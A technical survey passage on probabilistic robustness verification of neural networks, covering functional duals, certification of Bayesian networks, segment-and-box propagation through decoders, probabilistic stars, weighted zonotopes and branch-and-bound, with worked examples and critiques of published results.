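Theorem 1 of Berrada and colleagues has two parts. For any choice of functions, g(λ) is at least as large as the true maximum of ψ. When ψ is an expectation, one choice makes the two equal:

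λ_K(y) = c(y), and λₖ(v) = E(λₖ₊₁(Xₖ₊₁) | Xₖ = v) for k = K − 1 down to 1.

They prove the first part by weak duality. For an expectation, the argument amounts to adding and subtracting the multipliers:

E[c(X_K)] = E[c(X_K) − λ_K(X_K)] + Σₖ E[λₖ₊₁(Xₖ₊₁) − λₖ(Xₖ)] + E[λ₁(X₁)].

All terms on the right except E[c(X_K)] cancel, so this is an identity. Each expectation on the right is at most the corresponding maximum in g(λ), because an average never exceeds the largest value. With the special choice, all the maxima except the last are zero, and the last is the original problem.

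Berrada and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a two-step example. The input X₀ lies between −1 and 1 and has mean 0 and variance 1. Given X₀, X₁ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean X₀² and variance 1, truncated to [0, 1]. The task is to bound the expected value of exp(−X₁). A worst-case method sets X₁ = 0, which gives a bound of 1. With a linear multiplier, λ(x) = θx, they get 0.37.

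That figure is too low to be a valid upper bound. The conditions on X₀ force it to be −1 or 1, so X₀² is always 1. But cutting a normal distribution with mean 1 off at 0 and 1 lowers its mean to 0.54, whereas the published calculation still uses 1. The true expected value of exp(−X₁) is 0.607. With the correct mean, the best linear multiplier gives

1 − (1 − 1/e) × 0.54 = 0.66.

This is still well below the worst-case answer of 1, and the error doesn't affect the theorem.

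### Markov's and Chernoff's inequalities as multipliers

What do simple multipliers give for a failure probability? Berrada and colleagues do not work this out, but it follows from their theorem. Treat the small network, f(x, z) = ReLU(x + z) − 2 with x between 0 and 0.5, as a single random layer that turns x into an output y. There is then one multiplier, λ, and if λ(y) is at least c(y) for every possible output, the first maximum is at most zero. This leaves

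P(f(x, z) ≥ 0) ≤ max over x of E[λ(f(x, z))].

Any curve above the step from 0 to 1 gives a bound, and the aim is to find one with a small average.

The output is never below −2, so the line λ(y) = (y + 2)/2 is 0 at the lowest output and 1 at the threshold. The bound is half the mean of ReLU(x + z), the same bound that Markov's inequality gives. At x = 0.5 that mean is 0.698, so the bound is 0.349.

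The exponential curve λ(y) = exp(ty) gives a Chernoff bound, which is 0.332 at the best t, about 1.55. Scaling and shifting the curve so that it is 0 at y = −2 and 1 at y = 0 lowers the bound to 0.288. The multiplier can also be a function of x + z, the value before the ReLU. A parabola there gives Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's.

| Multiplier | Inequality | Failure bound |
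|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the output | Markov | 0.349 |
| Exponential in the output | Chernoff | 0.332 |
| Parabola in x + z | Cantelli | 0.308 |
| Exponential in the output, scaled and shifted | | 0.288 |
| Step at x + z = 2 | exact | 0.0668 |

Every smooth curve in the table gives a bound at least four times too high, while the linear dual reached 0.069 on this network with a well-chosen box. Exponentials do much better when failure is rare. If the threshold is 4 instead of 2, the true probability is 0.00023, compared with bounds of 0.174 from Markov's inequality and 0.0022 from the Chernoff bound, which uses an exponential.

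The linear dual does far worse than the functional dual when different inputs fail on different draws. In the earlier example, with x in [−3, 3] and failure when |x − z| < 0.1, the linear dual cannot certify a bound below 0.998, although the pointwise failure probability is 0.080. With f(x, z) = 0.1 − |x − z| and the multiplier exp(10y), the expected value of the multiplier is largest at x = 0, where it is 0.215, so the failure probability is at most 0.215 for every x in the interval. The functional dual averages over z before maximizing over x, while the linear dual maximizes first. The 0.215 bound therefore applies to each fixed x, not to the probability that some x in the interval fails.

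### Choosing functions one can compute with

The exact multiplier λₖ(v) is the probability that the network fails given that layer k has the value v. For the small network, this is a step at x + z = 2. For a deep ReLU decoder, it is 1 on the failing first-layer values and 0 elsewhere, and the boundary between these regions can have exponentially many pieces. A verifier would have to find that boundary, integrate the Gaussian over the failing side, and maximize the result over x. With the exact multiplier, the other maximizations are trivial, but the last is as hard as the original problem. Because verifying even deterministic networks is NP-hard, Berrada and colleagues restrict the search to families of functions with a few adjustable parameters.

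Linear functions take the least computation. On a deterministic network, they reproduce the dual of Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, and so give the same bound as the linear relaxation. Quadratic functions, with a further relaxation of each layer's maximum, reproduce a known semidefinite program for ReLU networks.

On a random layer, a linear multiplier uses only the mean of the randomness. Suppose x + z and the output both have linear multipliers in the small network, with z cut off at ±3. The mean of z is zero, so its spread affects the bound only through the range of x + z, from −3 to 3.5. Including the probability outside the box, the failure bound is then 0.945, compared with 0.349 when the verifier could compute the mean of the ReLU exactly.

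To use more of the distribution, Berrada and colleagues add an exponential term at the first layer:

λ₁(v) = αᵀv + exp(γᵀv + κ).

They apply it to deterministic networks whose input is an image μ plus independent noise ω. The noise must be sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which means that E[exp(tωᵢ)] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. Its tails are then no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the first layer computes v = W(μ + ω) + b, then

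E[exp(γᵀv + κ)] ≤ exp(γᵀ(Wμ + b) + κ + σ²‖Wᵀγ‖²/2).

The published version of this bound omits γᵀWμ and can be too small when that term is positive. For a decoder with Gaussian z, the same calculation gives an exact value, with ‖Vᵀγ‖²/2 as the last term. The next layer's maximum now contains an exponential, and Berrada and colleagues bound that maximum by solving a convex problem.

Classifiers need one more step, because the specification concerns the softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. The last maximum then has the form

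max over y between l and u of μᵀsoftmax(y) − λᵀy,

where μ now selects the class or classes of interest. This function can have several local maxima. At each one, every score is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or strictly between them, which makes 3^d cases for d classes. In each case the remaining unknowns reduce to the roots of a polynomial in one variable, so the algorithm can check every candidate. Ten classes give 59,049 cases, which a cluster of processors can handle in milliseconds. A hundred classes would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so this exact step is limited to problems with few classes.

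The maxima inside the dual may be approximate while gradient descent tunes the multipliers. Only the final evaluation must compute them exactly or use guaranteed upper bounds.

### The cost of bounded support

The method assumes that the values at every layer stay in a known bounded range with probability 1. Gaussian variables violate this assumption, so for a decoder the remedy is again a truncation box.

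Random weights far outnumber latent coordinates. Berrada and colleagues truncated each Gaussian weight to within three standard deviations of its mean and verified the truncated network. An MNIST network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons has 101,770 weights and biases. If they are independent, the chance that an untruncated draw has all of them within three standard deviations is less than 10⁻¹¹⁹. Extending a bound to the untruncated network by adding the probability of a draw outside these ranges would therefore make it vacuous. Keeping 99% of draws inside would require ranges of about ±5.3 standard deviations.

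The certificates for Bayesian networks therefore apply only to the truncated network. The untruncated network probably behaves almost identically, because truncation slightly moves just 0.27% of the weights in a typical draw, but this argument is not a proof. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* makes the same criticism and offers an alternative that accepts ordinary Gaussian weights.

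### Two guarantees for random weights

Wicker and colleagues bound the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights is safe for every input in a set, whereas Berrada and colleagues bound the average softmax output over all draws. Berrada and colleagues argue that the average is more practical because users of Bayesian networks normally average the predictions of many draws. That is a good reason if the deployed system averages, but a system that draws one set of weights and acts on it needs the guarantee from Wicker and colleagues.

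Neither guarantee implies the other. With two classes, suppose 60% of draws give the correct class a probability of 0.45 and the other 40% give it 0.99. The average is 0.67, so the averaged prediction is correct although most draws are wrong. If instead 90% of draws give the correct class 0.51 and the rest give it 0, the average is 0.46, so the averaged prediction is wrong although 90% of draws are right.

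Safety can be defined more strictly, so that a draw is safe only when the correct class has a probability above a. Wicker and colleagues' results then imply that the average probability of the correct class is at least a times the probability of safety. If a = 0.8 and the probability of safety is 0.9, the average is at least 0.72.

### Collecting boxes of safe weights

Wicker and colleagues bound the probability of safety from below by looking for regions of weight space in which every network is safe. Their algorithm draws a weight vector and builds a box around it, with a margin for each weight based on its spread. Bound propagation then carries the input set and the weight box through the network together. Each layer multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain activations, and the smallest and largest values of each product occur at the corners of the two ranges. If the output range is safe,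 the algorithm keeps the box.

For independent Gaussian weights, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, and summing these products over non-overlapping boxes gives the lower bound. Random draws are used only to choose where to look for boxes, so the bound is proved rather than guaranteed only at some confidence level.

The product shrinks quickly as the number of weights grows. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* reports that, with 1,000 weights, even the best-placed box extending three standard deviations in each direction contains less than 8% of the probability. Adding boxes does not help much, because exponentially many would be needed.

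Wicker and colleagues nevertheless reported strong results on much larger networks. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, they certified a safety probability above 0.9 for more than half of 100 MNIST images. For two layers of 512, they reported a bound within 5% of an estimate from sampled weights. *Tight Verification* traces part of this success to an error in their published code. For each weight, the code adds up the probability covered by all the boxes, then multiplies these totals together. Suppose two boxes in two dimensions each cover a tenth of the probability along each axis, without overlapping on either axis. Their true total is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, but the code returns 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 because it also counts two regions that nobody checked. With two such boxes, each further weight doubles the factor by which the code overstates the total. The method described in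 the paper is correct, but the numbers from this code are not valid lower bounds.

After a search for the best box size, the corrected method certified an average safety probability of only 22% on the network with two layers of 512 units.

### Growing the boxes

*Tight Verification* improves on the corrected method by adjusting each box to the image and the network. Its first algorithm starts with a small box around the drawn weights and enlarges it until the safety check fails. The second also uses the gradient of the safety margin with respect to each weight to extend the box further in directions that raise the margin or leave it unchanged. Small changes to many weights leave the margin unchanged, because a weight feeding an inactive ReLU has no effect on the output until the ReLU switches on.

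With the same draws and the same starting size, both algorithms give bounds at least as high as those from fixed boxes. In the experiments, each method used the same number of bound-propagation runs per image. The table shows the average certified safety probability for fixed boxes and for the gradient-guided algorithm. The radius is the largest permitted change to any pixel.

| Network | Radius | Fixed boxes (%) | Gradient-guided boxes (%) |
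|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 256 | 0.025 | 22.0 | 51.2 |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 512 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0 | 35.6 |

The gains are large for one hidden layer and small for two. On CIFAR-10 the perturbation radius is zero, so the result covers only the effect of random weights on unaltered images, and only the last three layers have random weights.

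The six MNIST networks in the table come from Wicker and colleagues. Their weights have standard deviations of only about 10⁻⁵, so draws differ very little and verifying these networks is close to verifying deterministic ones. Consistent with this, 89% of the correctly classified images had a certified probability above 99.9% or below 0.1% on the network with one layer of 256 neurons. Two further MNIST networks in the same paper are a better test of random weights because their standard deviations are about 10⁻³. Gradient-guided boxes raised the average from 58.6% to 71.8% for the network with two layers of 50 neurons, and from 49.8% to 56.4% for the one with two layers of 150.

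These are the strongest results for safe-weight boxes among the works discussed here, but the comparison covers only the method of Wicker and colleagues, not BNN-DP. BNN-DP, a 2023 algorithm by Adams and colleagues, uses dynamic programming to compute upper and lower bounds on a Bayesian neural network's predictions.

Weight boxes can also bound the averaged prediction without truncating the Gaussian. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* computes the lowest and highest softmax value in each box, weights them by the box's probability, and assigns the uncovered probability the worst possible value, which is 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper bound. If the boxes cover 90% of the probability, the two bounds differ by at least 0.1. On one photograph of a speed-limit sign, the method proved that the average probability of the correct class is at least 0.81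 when every pixel may change by up to 2/255. The paper reports useful certificates for convolutional networks with 471,000 parameters, but only when training had already made them robust to attacks.

The same paper also computes an upper bound on the probability of safety by collecting boxes in which every network is unsafe. This bound shows whether a low certified value reflects a weak proof or an unsafe network.

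### Robust accuracy on MNIST

Berrada and colleagues tested their dual on the same six MNIST networks, with weights truncated to three standard deviations. They measured the share of the first 500 test images for which the averaged prediction provably stays correct under every permitted change to the pixels. The baseline was linear bound propagation, which lets every weight take its worst value within its range. The functional dual used linear multipliers, so its penalties contain only the mean of each weight. But the ranges for the hidden layers still come from the worst-case calculation.

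An attack that searches for misclassified images provides an upper limit on the true share. The table gives all three percentages.

| Hidden layers | Radius | Bound propagation | Functional dual | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 67.0 | 77.2 | 82.6 |
| 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 66.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 60.2 | 74.6 | 82.8 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 57.0 | 70.0 | 79.4 |
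| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 79.6 | 87.4 | 89.2 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4 | 42.4 | 74.8 |

For a network with one layer of 512 units, the dual closes almost two thirds of the gap between the baseline and the attack. For the largest network, it closes less than a tenth of the gap, and 32% of the images remain undecided. Bound propagation took about 17 seconds per image, and the dual added about 520 seconds on a graphics processor.

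The ranges for the hidden layers matter as much as the multipliers. When Berrada and colleagues computed these ranges with interval bounds instead of linear ones, the functional dual certified less than linear bound propagation does on its own for all six networks. For the network with one layer of 512 units, it certified 57.0%. The weights hardly vary, so these results provide little evidence about networks with substantial randomness.

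### Detecting unfamiliar images

A second experiment examined detectors that flag an image as unfamiliar when the network's confidence, defined as its highest average softmax probability, is low. An attacker may slightly alter an unfamiliar image to raise this confidence. The experiment measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a familiar image receives a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. Verified upper limits on the confidence of altered images give a certified AUC, which is a lower bound on the detector's AUC under attack.

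The largest gains were on dropout networks. One of these, VGG-64, is a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with 64 filters in its first layers and only about half a million parameters. Dropout acts on a single layer of 128 neurons near the end, so most of the network is deterministic. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a similar set with other classes. At a radius of 0.001, bound propagation certified an AUC of 0% and the functional dual certified 29.5%, while the attack-based upper limit was 67.4%. Bound propagation took a median of 372 seconds per image, and the dual added only 49 seconds.

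An AUC of 29.5% is still a weak guarantee. A detector that ignores the image and assigns a random confidence has an AUC of 50%, and no attack can reduce it. Of the nine combinations of network and radius that Berrada and colleagues tested, the dual certified more than 50% in only two. Both involved a small Bayesian network distinguishing digits from letters. The certified AUCs were 65.0% and 53.1%, and the upper limits found by attacks were 86.9% and 88.6%, respectively.

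### Noise with a partly known distribution

The third experiment tested the exponential term on a deterministic convolutional network with 9,972 neurons, trained on MNIST. The unfamiliar images contained random noise, and the certificate had to hold for every noise distribution that stays within ±0.04 per pixel and is sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.1. Bound propagation, which uses only the range, certified an AUC of 5.4%. Linear multipliers, which also use the mean, certified 5.6%, and the exponential term raised this to 23.2%. Bound propagation took 228 seconds, and the linear and exponential versions added 662 and 761 seconds, respectively.

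The exponential term clearly accounts for the gain, because the linear version had nearly the same running time and almost no effect. The certificate in this test covers all independent, mean-zero noise within ±0.04, which makes it more general than its description suggests. The sub-Gaussian condition excludes none of this noise, because by Hoeffding's lemma any mean-zero variable in that range is sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.04, a stronger property than the one assumed. Using σ = 0.04 in the formula would cover the same noise and could only tighten the bound.

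## Carrying a distribution through the decoder as weighted segments and boxes

A verifier can carry the distribution of z through the decoder layer by layer, instead of bounding the decoder's output with one function of z. It keeps a list of pieces, each with a known probability, and adds up the probabilities of the pieces that fail. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) does this for a latent variable that moves along a straight line. Its verifier, ApproxLine, returns lower and upper bounds on a probability. Mirman, Hägele and colleagues published the method as GenProve in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021).

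### Splitting a segment at each ReLU

The user picks two latent codes, e₁ and e₂, usually by running an encoder on two images. The latent variable is a random point between them:

e = e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), with α uniform between 0 and 1.

A linear layer turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so the verifier only needs to compute the new end points. A ReLU bends the segment wherever a coordinate changes sign. If a coordinate is a at one end and b at the other, with opposite signs, it crosses zero a fraction a/(a − b) of the way along. ApproxLine cuts the segment at every such crossing. Because the distribution on the segment is uniform, each piece gets a share of the old weight in proportion to its length before the ReLU. Each piece stays straight after the ReLU, and the distribution on it stays uniform.

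Repeating this for every layer gives the exact output distribution. Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced this exact method in 2019 as ExactLine, and it works well for classifiers. Decoders are harder to handle because their outputs bend much more. In the worst case, the number of segments grows exponentially with the number of layers. Mirman and colleagues expect better generators to produce more segments.

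ApproxLine therefore replaces some groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes. A box keeps the total weight of the segments it replaces, but the verifier no longer knows how that weight is distributed inside it. Interval bounds carry the box through the remaining layers. At the output, let D be the set of outputs that have the property:

lower bound = weight of the segment parts in D + weight of the boxes entirely in D;

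upper bound = weight of the segment parts in D + weight of the boxes that touch D.

The gap between the bounds is the total weight of the boxes that lie partly inside D and partly outside it. A box entirely inside or entirely outside D does not widen the gap, however large it is.

The rule for choosing which segments to box has two settings, p and k. Before each convolutional layer, the verifier goes through every chain of more than 1,000 points in order and boxes consecutive segments together. It ends a box when it reaches a segment longer than a fraction p of the segments in the chain, or when it has passed a fraction 1/k of the points. It then skips one segment and starts a new box. If the GPU runs out of memory, the verifier restarts with a larger p and a smaller k, which produce fewer and coarser pieces.

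### A chain of five points

Mirman and colleagues illustrate the method with a decoder that produces "images" of only two pixels. The path between the two codes becomes a chain through five points:

(1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5), (3.5, 2).

Its four segments have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. These are their shares of the latent path, so they need not match their lengths in the image. For example, the second segment has the same weight as the first but is less than a quarter as long.

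The classifier applies a ReLU to both pixels. The first pixel changes sign halfway along the first segment and halfway along the third, so the verifier cuts both segments in half. This leaves six segments with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The first five now lie close together, and one box with weight 0.6 can replace them. The box covers values from 0 to 1 for the first pixel and from 2 to 4.5 for the second.

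After the last linear layer, the whole box lies in the region where the classifier chooses class 1. The remaining segment does not lie entirely in this region, because it contains a point where the score for class 1 is 2.75 and the score for the competing class is 3. Counting only the pieces that lie entirely in the region gives a lower bound of 0.6 on the probability that the classifier chooses class 1.

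The segment starts at (1, 4.5), a corner of the box, so part of it belongs to class 1 and the true probability is strictly between 0.6 and 1. Since the distribution on the segment is known, the verifier can cut the segment where the two scores are equal and add the exact probability of the part in class 1. The box lies entirely in class 1, so the lower and upper bounds are then equal and the relaxation loses no precision.

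### The small network

For the network f(x, z) = ReLU(x + z) − 2 at x = 0.5, the latent space is a line, so the segment z ∈ [−3, 3] covers all of it except the truncated tails. This example requires a Gaussian distribution on the segment instead of a uniform one. The method allows this by giving each piece the Gaussian probability of its range of z.

The ReLU changes sign at z = −0.5. The piece below has weight 0.307 and collapses to the single output −2. The piece above has weight 0.690, and its outputs run from −2 to 1.5. The output reaches zero at z = 1.5, so the failing part has weight

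P(1.5 ≤ z ≤ 3) = 0.0655.

Draws outside [−3, 3] have probability 0.0027 and may or may not fail, so the failure probability is between 0.0655 and 0.0682. The exact value is 0.0668. A uniform distribution on the same segment would give a failure probability of 0.25, so the choice of distribution affects the result far more here than the truncation does.

Boxes that are too wide make the bounds much looser. Suppose the verifier uses six boxes, each one unit of z wide. The box for z between 2 and 3 always fails and has weight 0.021. The box for z between 1 and 2 has outputs from −0.5 to 0.5, so its weight of 0.136 counts only towards the upper bound. The other four never fail. The resulting interval is 0.021 to 0.160, and nearly all of its width comes from the box that contains the threshold.

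### Why convex relaxations fail on generated images

Suppose e₁ decodes to a face turned left and e₂ to the same face turned right. The path between them passes through frontal views. A convex set that contains both end images must also contain their pixel-by-pixel average, which shows two overlapping, half-transparent faces. A verifier that relies on a convex relaxation has to prove the property for this image too. If the classifier gets it wrong, the proof for the whole path fails, however tight the relaxation is. ApproxLine's boxes are also convex, but each covers only a short stretch of the path, where the images differ little.

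Mirman and colleagues infer that PROVEN, which computes the probability that a linear lower bound is positive, could prove only a probability of 0 on such a path, but their argument supports an upper limit of one half. The relaxation pairs the midpoint of the latent path with the average image, so if that image fails, the linear bound cannot be positive at the midpoint. The bound can still be positive on almost half of the path, to one side of the midpoint.

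Their experiments don't test this possibility. They ran the convex methods without tracking probabilities inside the relaxed set, so these methods could prove only that a property holds everywhere on the path or nowhere on it. Two of the methods tested use zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. On 100 pairs of MNIST digits, the two zonotope methods proved nothing. Exact splitting solved all of these problems but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

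### Tests on faces

The main test used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". The decoder had 32 latent dimensions and 74,128 neurons, and produced images of 64 by 64 pixels. A separate detector with 24,676 neurons predicted the attributes of these images. For each attribute, the task was to bound the probability that the detector's prediction at a random point on the path matches its prediction at e₁.

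Mirman and colleagues drew 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes and averaged the bounds over pairs and attributes. ApproxLine's bounds were less than 0.002 wide on average, and it ran in less than 30 seconds. A hybrid zonotope method was fast but proved nothing, and exact splitting often ran out of memory on the 12 GB graphics card.

The probability can be low even when the interval is tight. The interval measures only how well the detector and the decoder agree, and because both are trained networks, a low value may come from either. One experiment used this measure to compare four autoencoders on one photograph and its mirror image. Turning a head should leave all 40 attributes unchanged. The verifier proved that 32 of them stayed correct along the whole path between the two images, and for the others it computed the fraction of the path on which the detector was correct. Each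 computation took less than 50 seconds, and the widest interval was narrower than 3 × 10⁻⁶.

In another case, the path started at one photograph and added the latent direction for "moustache". The verifier proved that 30 of the 40 attributes never changed, including "bald" and "young". It also proved that the answer for "no beard" stayed the same on a fraction of the path between 0.83522 and 0.83528. The change on the remaining sixth may not be a mistake, since the path adds facial hair. The last digits of these bounds may be unreliable, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and the program runs on a graphics card, which rounds.

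### The comparison with sampling

Mirman and colleagues report that sampling took about as long as ApproxLine but gave much wider bounds. This result depends heavily on the rules of their comparison. They required sampling to produce a Clopper–Pearson interval (a standard interval for an unknown proportion) with 99.99% confidence and a width of 0.002, which was ApproxLine's own best result. If a method ran out of time after 60 seconds, they recorded its interval as [0, 1].

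The number of samples needed depends on the true probability. About 5,000 are enough if all the samples agree, but a probability near one half takes about 3.8 million. Stopping as soon as an interval is narrow enough would make the stated confidence wrong, so the procedure threw away the first set of samples and drew a new one, which roughly doubled the work.

A sampling run that stops early can still give a narrow interval. At 99.99% confidence, the interval is at most about 0.004 wide after a million samples and about 0.012 after 100,000. The scoring rule replaced such intervals with one of width 1. The comparison shows that ApproxLine reaches a width of 0.002 sooner on these paths, with no chance of sampling error, but not how much wider the sampled intervals would have been after the same 60 seconds. A fairer test would have fixed the number of samples in advance and reported the interval.

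### The limit to one latent direction

A Gaussian draw from the 32-dimensional latent space lands on any given segment between two codes with probability zero, so even an exact result for the segment gives no bound on the failure probability of a decoder that draws z from its full distribution. Sampling can estimate that probability because it is not restricted to segments. The average over 100 pairs also does not bound the result for any other pair.

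The guarantee is still useful when the path itself matters, for example as a model of a gradual change to an image. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, express many kinds of image change as latent directions, and their *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper* connects their method to GenProve's code. But the probability in P(f(x, z) ≥ 0) ≤ ε covers all directions of z at once, so bounding it requires pieces with more dimensions than a segment.

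### Stars with a Gaussian inside

Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues introduced probabilistic stars, or ProbStars, in 2023. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines one by a centre c, a matrix V and a list of linear inequalities on a Gaussian vector α:

x = c + Vα, where Cα ≤ d and α is normal with mean μ and covariance Σ.

The star has probability P(Cα ≤ d). A linear layer changes only c and V. When a neuron can be positive or negative, exact propagation splits the star in two and adds one inequality to each part, so the parts are polytopes in latent space. For the small network at x = 0.5, the final inequalities are 1.5 ≤ z ≤ 3, and the probability of failure is 0.0655, the same as with the segment.

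In several dimensions, the probability of a star has no simple formula, so the tool estimates it numerically. Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that the result is therefore not a guaranteed bound, even though the sets are propagated exactly. They reran one problem on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, for which the originally reported probability was 1.87 × 10⁻⁵, and obtained 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ on eight processor cores, 0.68 × 10⁻⁵ on four and 0.72 × 10⁻⁵ on one. An error of this size is harmless if ε is 0.01, but it means the method cannot be called sound. Tran, Choi and colleagues have since built ProbStars into *StarV*, a general verification tool.

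### Zonotopes with weights

Goubault and Putot keep the probabilities guaranteed by dividing the range of each input into intervals with known weights, a representation called an interval Dempster–Shafer structure. To add two independent inputs, they add every interval of one to every interval of the other and multiply the weights. After the first layer, however, the neurons depend on the same inputs, and a separate list of intervals for each neuron loses this dependence, as plain interval bounds do.

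They solve this by combining the inputs once, at the start. Every combination of input intervals forms a small box, whose weight is the product of the interval weights. Each box then goes through the network as a zonotope, which represents how the neurons depend on the shared inputs. The weights and the number of zonotopes stay the same from layer to layer.

A toy network shows how much this helps. One of its outputs is

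ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b),

with a uniform between −2 and 2 and b uniform between −1 and 1, and the question is how often the output is at most −2. The answer is never, apart from draws with b exactly 1, which have probability zero. With 100 intervals per input, separate lists for each neuron give an upper bound of 0.07. One large zonotope for all inputs, with the distribution attached to its coefficients, gives 0.26. The combined method reaches 0.25 with only two intervals per input, and with more intervals it converges to tight bounds.

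Goubault and Putot timed their method against ProbStars on the same laptop, for one property of a collision-avoidance network with five inputs:

| Method | Processor cores | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| ProbStars, exact sets | 8 | 3,614 |
| ProbStars, exact sets | 1 | 12,542 |
| ProbStars, approximate sets | 8 | 425 |
| ProbStars, approximate sets | 1 | 1,489 |
| Weighted zonotopes | 1 | 46 |

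The weighted zonotopes gave bounds about as tight as the approximate ProbStars. In a second run, the program chose the intervals automatically and proved in 112 seconds that the probability is at most 0.0276. This is half the approximate ProbStar bound, but still more than a thousand times too high if the ProbStar estimates of about 10⁻⁵ are close to the true probability. The input distribution was a Gaussian truncated at three standard deviations, and without the truncation, draws outside the box would raise the bound to about 0.041.

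The number of pieces makes this method hard to use on decoders. The automatic run used 5, 81, 38, 5 and 5 intervals for the five inputs, which produced 384,750 zonotopes. Even with two intervals per coordinate, a decoder with 32 latent coordinates would need more than four billion zonotopes. The method therefore suits networks with a few latent variables, or with a few that matter much more than the rest.

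It improves on ApproxLine for such networks because it can include the conditioning input. The verifier represents x by a single interval with weight 1 and divides only z. In the small network, with x anywhere in [0, 0.5] and six unit-wide intervals for z, the pieces that can fail for some x have a total weight of 0.157. Adding the probability of draws outside the truncation box gives 0.160, an upper bound on the joint failure probability and therefore on the pointwise one. With finer intervals, this bound approaches 0.0682.

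The weights can also describe a partly known distribution, such as Goubault and Putot's example of a Gaussian whose mean and variance lie in given ranges. The verifier represents such a distribution by lower and upper limits on its cumulative distribution function, and the resulting bounds hold for every distribution between these limits. For a conditional variational autoencoder, one run could therefore cover all the distributions of z that arise from a set of inputs.

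### Inputs with unknown dependence

Weighted zonotopes require independent inputs. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) removes this requirement. It allows each weight to be a range instead of a number, and describes the dependence between variables by a copula, the function that combines separate cumulative probabilities into a joint one. The user needs to supply only lower and upper bounds on the copula.

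For each combination of intervals, the method computes the smallest and largest probability that the bounds allow. It adds these up to get bounds on the copula after the next layer. A ReLU complicates the calculation because it moves all negative values to exactly zero, and the method cannot determine how much probability lands there. The method therefore merges every interval that reaches zero or below into one piece, which keeps the bounds sound but loosens them.

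Most decoders draw independent latent coordinates, so they do not need this generality at the input. It also makes the computation grow exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, whereas the number of weighted zonotopes depends only on the inputs. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method, and they expect to need better rules for merging pieces before it can handle standard benchmarks.

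## Splitting the latent space until the bounds meet

Goubault and Putot divide each latent coordinate into intervals and combine these into boxes, many of which lie where the output is far from the threshold. Branch and bound chooses where to cut as it runs. It bounds the network's output on a box and records the result if the bounds show which side of the threshold the output is on. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and repeats the process on each half. Boetius and colleagues adapted this method from worst-case verification to probabilities in a program called PV.

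### Adding up the boxes

PV starts with one box that covers the whole latent space and with the trivial bounds 0 and 1 on the failure probability. In each round it takes the most probable boxes from its list, because settling those moves the bounds furthest. Bound propagation then gives a range for f on each box. If the lowest value is at least 0, every draw in the box fails. If the highest value is below 0, no draw in the box fails. Boxes of both kinds leave the list, and the bounds on the failure probability change:

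new lower bound = old lower bound + P(boxes in which every draw fails);

new upper bound = old upper bound − P(boxes in which no draw fails).

PV cuts each remaining box in two and puts the halves back on the list. It stops once the bounds show whether the failure probability exceeds ε.

Both bounds hold after every round if the ranges from bound propagation are valid, so a user can stop at any time. The boxes overlap only on their faces, which have probability zero, so the probability of any group of boxes is the sum of their individual probabilities. The boxes counted in the lower bound contain only failing draws, so their total probability cannot exceed the failure probability. The boxes subtracted from the upper bound contain only safe draws, so their total cannot exceed the probability of a safe draw. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the boxes still on the list.

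PV handles correlated Gaussians by adding a linear layer that turns independent coordinates into correlated ones, so the probability of a box is still a simple product. It also accepts properties that combine several probabilities, such as a limit on the ratio of two groups' approval rates. For these, it refines the bounds on each probability in parallel and combines them with interval arithmetic.

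Gaussian latent variables don't have to be truncated to a box, because PV can split unbounded intervals. If a coordinate is unbounded on both sides, PV cuts it at 0. It cuts a half-line [a, ∞) at max(2a, 1), which gives the cut points 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and it mirrors these on the negative side. The outermost boxes remain infinite, but their probability soon becomes negligible. Until PV resolves them, their probability counts towards the gap between the bounds.

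### The small network, cut by cut

On f(x, z) = ReLU(x + z) − 2 with x = 0.5, these rules produce convenient cuts. Interval bounds are enough:

| Box for z | Range of f | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all z | −2 to ∞ | undecided | 0 | 1 |
| z ≤ 0 | −2 to −1.5 | safe | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | safe | 0 | 0.1587 |
| z ≥ 2 | 0.5 to ∞ | fails | 0.0228 | 0.1587 |
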